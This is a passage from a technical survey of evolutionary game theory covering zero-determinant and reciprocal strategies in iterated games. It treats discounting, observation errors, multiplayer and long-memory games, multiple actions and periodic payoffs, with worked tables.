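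In Stewart and Plotkin's 2015 paper, players also evolve how much they invest when they cooperate. The benefit was linear in the 2014 experiment, but here it is an S-shaped function of total investment, so it eventually levels off. Each unit a player invests lowers its payoff by c₀. Selection raises investment as long as one more unit increases the investor's benefit by more than c₀.

Two self-cooperators invest at the same time, so their joint investment settles where the marginal benefit equals c₀. A self-alternator invests alone, so it has to invest that whole amount itself, twice what each self-cooperator invests. Among self-defectors, the investment level drifts because they never make the investment.

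The strategy therefore affects which game evolves. Depending on c₀ and the shape of the benefit function, stable self-cooperators can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a harmony game, and stable self-alternators in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Snowdrift game. Payoffs no longer rise without limit, so a collapse like the one reported in 2014 need not occur.

### Large populations with frequent mutations

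All the chain's predictions assume that one strategy fills the population at a time. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* drops this assumption and gets a very different result. In its donation games, populations of 1,000 and 10,000 players reached high levels of cooperation even when C/B was as high as 0.997. At that ratio, robust self-cooperators fill only a thousandth of their cube, while robust self-defectors fill half of theirs.

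Part of the explanation is that frequent mutations more quickly produce strategies like tit-for-tat, which can invade a defecting population in small clusters. The mutation rate also affects how long cooperation lasts. Cooperation usually ends when drift makes the residents too lenient. With 100 players, more mutation shortens the cooperative periods. With 500 or 1,000, it maintains a mixture of strategies that slows the drift towards always cooperate, so cooperation lasts at least as long as it does with less mutation.

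Raising the mutation rate increases cooperation only up to a point, beyond which mutation overwhelms selection. With 1,000 players and strong selection, populations spent more time defecting than cooperating when the mutation rate was below 0.0001 per player per generation. They cooperated nearly all the time at rates between 0.005 and 0.05, and at higher rates cooperation stayed at intermediate levels.

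The mutants also differ from Stewart and Plotkin's. Each probability has a one-third chance of being almost 0, a one-third chance of being almost 1, and otherwise takes a random value in between. This makes strict reciprocators much more common. At C/B = 0.997, about one in six self-cooperators drawn this way is robust, compared with one in a thousand under uniform mutation. Switching to uniform mutation in these simulations greatly reduced the populations' payoffs.

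## Discounting, longer memories, more players and more actions

The results so far assume two players with two moves each, a memory of one round, fixed payoffs and a game that never ends. The proof of Akin's identity uses only the rule by which X picks its next move, so a version of the identity holds without any of these restrictions. However, how much it implies about payoffs and equilibria varies a lot from one extension to another.

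### Games that may end

Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability w, which is less than 1. A player then cares about the expected total payoff. Dividing this by the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − w), gives a payoff per round in which round n has weight (1 − w)w^(n−1). The outcome frequencies need the same weights:

v = (1 − w)(v_1 + w v_2 + w² v_3 + …).

X cooperates in the first round with probability p_0 and in round n + 1 with probability v_n · p. X's weighted rate of cooperation is therefore (1 − w)p_0 + w v · p. It is also v · (1, 1, 0, 0), so

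v · (w p − (1, 1, 0, 0)) + (1 − w)p_0 = 0.

The entries of v add up to 1, so the last term can move inside the product. The equation becomes v · (p* − (1, 1, 0, 0)) = 0, where each entry of p* is w times the entry of p, plus (1 − w)p_0. This is the original identity for a player who in each round uses p with probability w and otherwise cooperates with probability p_0, as in the first round. The earlier formulas for φ, χ, κ and λ still work with p* in place of p.

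The opening move affects only one coordinate. Changing p_0 adds the same amount to all four entries of p*, which changes γ and therefore κ, but leaves φ, χ and λ alone. Tit-for-tat, whose κ was undefined, now has

κ = p_0 R + (1 − p_0)P.

In the donation game, tit-for-tat has λ = 0 and χ = (wB − C)/(B − wC). With B = 3, C = 1 and w = 0.9, χ is 0.81. A tit-for-tat player who opens with cooperation is a complier, and one who opens with defection is an extortioner. As w approaches 1, χ approaches 1 and the difference between the two disappears.

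Discounting also limits what X can enforce, because the entries of p* cannot differ by more than w. Under the conventional payoffs, X can hold Y to exactly 2 only if the largest and smallest entries of p* differ by at least 1/2, which is impossible if w < 1/2. At w = 1/2, X can do it by opening with a coin toss and then playing (1, 0, 1/2, 0), which makes p* equal to the familiar (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

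For a self-cooperator that opens with cooperation, Akin's two inequalities become

(T − R)(1 − w + w p_dc) ≤ (R − S)w(1 − p_cd)
(T − R)(1 − w + w p_dd) ≤ (R − P)w(1 − p_cd).

These are exact conditions for an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Always defect is still the test for the second condition, and (0, 1, 1, 1), opening with defection, is the test for the first. Repeat now fails the conditions, so it no longer needs a special exclusion. The table gives the smallest w at which each strategy is an equilibrium.

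| Strategy | Conventional payoffs | Donation game, B = 3, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | None below 1 | 1/2 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, with g as defined earlier | None below 1 | None below 1 |

Any discounting (w < 1) excludes the strategies on the boundary of the undiscounted region, because Y gains from a defection before X can respond. With the conventional payoffs and w = 0.9, generous tit-for-tat can forgive at most 26 per cent of defections, compared with 33 per cent without discounting.

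Self-defectors that open with defection also have exact equilibrium conditions, and discounting relaxes them. The method does not give every equilibrium, because two copies of most other strategies pass through several outcomes before they settle, and under discounting those early rounds always affect the total payoff.

### Errors of observation

Suppose X misreads Y's last move with probability ε but remembers its own correctly. X cooperates with probability (1 − ε)p_cc + ε p_cd after cc, and with probability (1 − ε)p_cd + ε p_cc after cd. The probabilities after dc and dd mix in the same way. The identity holds for these four effective probabilities, so the payoff equation does too.

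The effective probability after cc is 1 only if p_cc = p_cd = 1, and a player with p_cd = 1 never stops cooperating with a constant defector. X therefore cannot both sustain mutual cooperation with certainty and punish defection. Akin's conditions for self-cooperators assume certain cooperation after cc, so they no longer identify any equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Equalizers are easier to preserve when X misreads some of Y's moves. If X misreads a tenth of them, the strategy (0.8125, 0.1875, 0.53125, 0.21875) has effective probabilities (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4). It keeps Y's average payoff at 2 in the conventional game and is still an equilibrium. In *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma*, Nakamura and Ueda describe general existence conditions for zero-determinant strategies under discounting or imperfect observation as an open problem.

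### Coordinates for n players and m rounds

In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin extend the coordinates to n players who remember m rounds. They reduce long memory to short memory by adding imaginary "shadow" players. Each real player has m − 1 shadows. The first copies the real player's last move, the next copies the first shadow's last move, and so on. The last moves of all nm players then record the last m rounds of the real game, so a memory-one strategy can respond to all m rounds.

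A strategy in this setting has 2^(nm) probabilities. The replacement basis in Stewart and Plotkin's preprint consists of

- nm payoff vectors, one for each player in each remembered round
- a constant
- nm − 1 markers for the total number of cooperative moves in memory
- 2^(nm) − 2nm markers for individual histories.

A player's long-run average payoff is the same whether it is measured one round back or five, so the nm payoff vectors contribute only n different payoffs to the equation.

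The number of probabilities becomes manageable if X only counts how often it cooperated and how often its opponents did. Such a strategy has ((n − 1)m + 1)(m + 1) of them.

| Players | Rounds remembered | Full strategy | Counting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 64 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 121 |

Stewart and Plotkin apply this to a public goods game. Each cooperator pays C, each contribution produces B, and all n players share the total equally. For three players who remember one round, the label for each outcome gives X's move (c or d) and the number of opponents who cooperated, so c1 means that X and one opponent cooperated, and d2 means that only X defected.

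| Outcome | X's payoff | Opponents' average payoff | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| c2 | B − C | B − C | 0 |
| c1 | 2B/3 − C | 2B/3 − C/2 | λ_c1 |
| c0 | B/3 − C | B/3 | λ_c0 |
| d2 | 2B/3 | 2B/3 − C | λ_d2 |
| d1 | B/3 | B/3 − C/2 | λ_d1 |
| d0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of cooperating after any outcome is 1 if X has just cooperated and 0 if not, minus

φ × [opponents' average − χ × X's payoff − (1 − χ)κ + extra term].

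The four extra terms must satisfy λ_c1 + λ_c0 = λ_d1 + λ_d2, so three of them are free. With φ, χ and κ, that makes six coordinates for six probabilities. Writing s̄ for the opponents' average long-run payoff, the payoff equation is

s̄ − χ s_X − (1 − χ)κ + λ_c1 v_c1 + λ_c0 v_c0 + λ_d2 v_d2 + λ_d1 v_d1 = 0.

One natural version of tit-for-tat cooperates with a probability equal to the share of opponents who just cooperated (1, 1/2 or 0). It has φ = 1/C, χ = 1 and no extra terms, so X always earns the average of its two opponents' payoffs. A three-player Grim, which cooperates only after c2, also has χ = 1. But its extra terms are C when two players cooperated and C/2 when one did, and X's lead over its opponents' average grows with the share of such rounds.

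### Larger groups

When a single mutant joins a group of n − 1 residents, each resident's payoff equation restricts the average payoff of its opponents. Only one of those opponents is the mutant. Suppose the residents are zero-determinant self-cooperators, so κ = B − C, and each falls short of B − C by L. The mutant's own shortfall is then

[(n − 1)χ − (n − 2)]L.

With three players this is (2χ − 1)L, so for χ below 1/2 the mutant gains whenever the residents lose. Under strong selection in a population of N, residents resist every mutant exactly when

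χ ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 1) + 1/(N − 1).

This agrees with the threshold in Stewart and Plotkin's general conditions. With N = 100, it rises quickly as groups grow:

| Group size | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest χ | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1 |

If the whole population plays as one group, the only robust self-cooperators that remain are those with χ = 1. These strategies resemble tit-for-tat, and errors disrupt their cooperation. For any fixed group size, though, a large enough population has a positive volume of robust self-cooperators.

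The gain from defecting also grows with group size. A player who defects saves C but loses its share of its own contribution, for a net gain of C − B/n. With B = 1.2 and C = 1, this is 0.4 in a pair and 0.88 in a group of ten. Stewart and Plotkin find that robust defection becomes more common relative to robust cooperation as groups grow. They checked their calculated volumes by testing a million random strategies of each type against 100,000 random mutants.

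Stewart and Plotkin's general conditions cover self-cooperators and self-defectors but not, for example, players who take turns. The conditions also depend on how often each outcome occurs when the mutant plays, so they are harder to apply than the two-player inequalities. Stewart and Plotkin propose testing four extreme kinds of mutant: one that never cooperates, one that always cooperates, one that avoids outcomes where everyone defects, and one that avoids outcomes where everyone cooperates. With longer memories, this saves less work than it seems to, because many different opponents avoid outcomes where everyone defects.

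For example, let X play the two-player donation game with B = 3 and C = 1, cooperating if Y cooperated in at least two of the last three rounds. A constant defector earns 0. An opponent who defects only after mutual cooperation, as Akin's (0, 1, 1, 1) does, earns 1.8. Both earn less than the 2 that X earns against itself. But X always cooperates with an opponent who defects in every third round, and that opponent earns 7/3.

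### Longer memories

That example belongs to a class with a simple exact test. Suppose X looks only at how many times Y cooperated in the last m rounds, and cooperates with probability r_k if the count was k. Let f_k be the long-run share of rounds in which the count is k. X cooperates at an average rate of Σ f_k r_k and Y at an average rate of Σ f_k k/m, so in the donation game

s_Y = Σ f_k (B r_k − Ck/m).

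If r_m = 1 and X opens with cooperation, two copies earn B − C. No opponent earns more if every term in brackets is at most B − C, which means

r_k ≤ 1 − (1 − k/m)(C/B).

Each of these conditions is also necessary, because an opponent who repeats a cycle of m moves, k of them cooperative, keeps the count at k and earns exactly the value of the k-th bracket. With m = 3 and B = 3C, X must cooperate with probability at most 8/9 after two cooperations out of three. The strategy above exceeds this limit.

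Self-defectors in this class need r_0 = 0 and r_k ≤ (k/m)(C/B). If the remaining probabilities are random, the shares of strategies that meet these conditions are easy to calculate. The table uses B/C = 1.5, which is equivalent to the two-player public goods game with B = 1.2 and C = 1.

| Rounds remembered | Self-cooperators that are equilibria | Self-defectors that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
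| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 14% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 0.63% | 0.00063% |

Both shares shrink as memory grows, but the defectors' share shrinks much faster. Stewart and Plotkin report the same pattern for their wider class of counting strategies. They explain that a longer memory helps X punish rare defections, but a defector already defects most of the time and so has little cooperation left to withhold as punishment.

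They also let memory length evolve, with B = 1.2, C = 1 and populations of ten players who initially remember one round. In two-player games, memory lengthened, cooperators replaced defectors and the average payoff rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defection stayed more common. Long memories spread because players who had them were better at invading non-robust populations, not because they made strategies more robust, since a robust strategy already resists opponents with any memory. When each remembered round reduced a player's payoff by 0.1, much shorter memories evolved and cooperation increased less.

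The test takes more work when the order of moves matters as well as the count. Testing every deterministic opponent with the same memory is still enough, but the number of these opponents rises from 16 for m = 1 to 65,536 for m = 2. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* describes a shortcut for cases where X reacts only to Y's last m moves. It is then enough to test deterministic opponents who look only at their own last m moves. There are 4 of these for m = 1, 16 for m = 2 and 256 for m = 3.

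Under Glynatsi and colleagues' partner condition for m = 2 in the donation game, a player who always cooperates after two cooperations must cooperate with probability at most 1 − C/B after two defections. After one cooperation and one defection, the player's probability of cooperating, averaged over the two possible orders, must be at most 1 − C/(2B). Only the average matters because an opponent who defects once produces both orders equally often. These conditions are exact, but they describe only the cooperative equilibria.

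### More than two actions

With d actions, X needs a probability for each action i after each outcome. Write p^i_jk for the probability of i after X played j and Y played k. The average of this probability must equal the long-run share of rounds in which X plays i:

Σ v_jk p^i_jk = v_i1 + v_i2 + … + v_id.

There is one such identity for each of the d actions. They add up to 1 = 1, so one is redundant and d − 1 remain. In *Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity*, Stewart and colleagues rewrite each of these as a payoff equation with its own φ, χ and κ and d² − 3 extra terms, which means one extra term with two actions, six with three and 118 with eleven. With two actions, the payoffs and the share of uneven rounds determine all the outcome frequencies. With three, there are nine frequencies, and the extra terms can outweigh anything the equation implies about the two payoffs.

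Zero-determinant strategies may not exist. If each of X's actions has a number c_i, the long-run average change in X's number from one round to the next is zero, by the same telescoping argument as before. To enforce a linear relation between payoffs, X must make the expected change after every outcome equal to some weighted sum of the two payoffs and a constant. But the change cannot be positive after X plays the action with the highest number, or negative after X plays the one with the lowest. So X must have one action for which the weighted sum is at most zero whatever Y does, and another for which it is at least zero whatever Y does. Nakamura and Ueda note that this condition is also sufficient in ordinary repeated games.

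Rock-paper-scissors fails the test. Suppose a win pays B − C, a loss −C and a draw B/2 − C. Each action can win, lose or draw, so the weighted sum takes the same three values for every action. It can satisfy both requirements only if it is always zero, which only restates that the two payoffs always add up to B − 2C. A player who picks each action a third of the time still gives every opponent an average payoff of B/2 − C. Like the biased coin in the Snowdrift game, this strategy fixes the opponent's payoff without being zero-determinant.

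Stewart and colleagues also asked whether varied play can survive in this game. Half of all random memory-one strategies resisted mutants who always make the same move, and the same half could invade a population of such players. Symmetry alone guarantees this result, because every strategy has a mirror image that treats wins as losses and losses as wins, and if one of the pair beats a constant player, the other loses to it. The more informative result is that varied strategies remained robust over a wide range of unequal costs, including some above the benefit.

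Their main application is a two-player public goods game in which players choose how much to invest. The total investment is multiplied by r, between 1 and 2, and shared equally. Suppose residents use only two levels, a high one, C_2, and a low one, C_1, as punishment. A mutant who invests nothing gets rC_1/2 from a resident who is punishing it, while residents earn (r − 1)C_2 from each other. In a large population, punishment can therefore work only if C_1/C_2 is below 2(r − 1)/r. For a population of N, the exact condition is

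C_1/C_2 < (r − 1)/[r/2 + 1/(N − 2)].

If this condition holds, some two-level strategy resists every mutant, including mutants that can choose from many more levels. With N = 1,000, residents must be able to cut their investment by about a third when r = 1.5 and by two thirds when r = 1.2.

This also means that a population can get stuck at a low level of investment. With 101 evenly spaced levels, N = 1,000 and r = 1.5, their formula gives at least 3,360 pairs of levels that support a robust strategy (the paper prints 3,600). All but 67 of these pairs exclude the highest level. In simulations with 100 players, populations with 11 levels earned more than those with two when r was low, because robust cooperation was rare with only two. At higher r, populations with 11 levels earned about 10 per cent less.

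A robust two-level strategy exists exactly when the condition holds, but the condition does not identify all the equilibria. The June 2026 classification is complete, but only for reactive strategies in additive games.

### Payoffs that change periodically

In Nakamura and Ueda's periodic Prisoner's Dilemma (March 2026), two sets of payoffs alternate as the players swap roles every round, like baseball teams taking turns at bat. The payoffs averaged over both roles form an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but the payoffs in a single round don't have to.

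They ask when X can force equal long-run payoffs, as tit-for-tat does in the ordinary game. The answer depends on X's lead, which is X's payoff minus Y's. The table shows the leads in two games, both with the conventional payoffs on average.

| Outcome | Game A, odd rounds | Game A, even rounds | Game B, odd rounds | Game B, even rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 4 | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| cd | −3 | −7 | −11 | 1 |
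| dc | 7 | 3 | −1 | 11 |
| dd | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

Their existence condition amounts to requiring that, in both odd and even rounds, one of X's moves gives X at least as large a lead as the other, whatever Y does. Defecting always meets this requirement in game A. In game B, X gets the larger lead by matching Y's move in odd rounds and doing the opposite in even rounds, so no memory-one strategy can enforce equal payoffs through the identity.

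Tit-for-tat equalises payoffs only under a further condition, that the leads at cc and dd in odd rounds have the same sum as those at cd and dc. In game A the sums are 6 and 4. The opponent, Y, can exploit the difference by repeating the moves c, d, d, c, starting in an even round. The leads are then −4, −3, −2 and 7, which puts Y ahead by half a point per round.

X can prevent this by taking the timing into account. If X plays (1, 0, 5/7, 0) after odd rounds and (1, 2/5, 1, 0) after even rounds, both players earn the same in the long run, whatever Y does. The result establishes the conditions under which such strategies exist, but it does not determine the equilibria of the periodic game.
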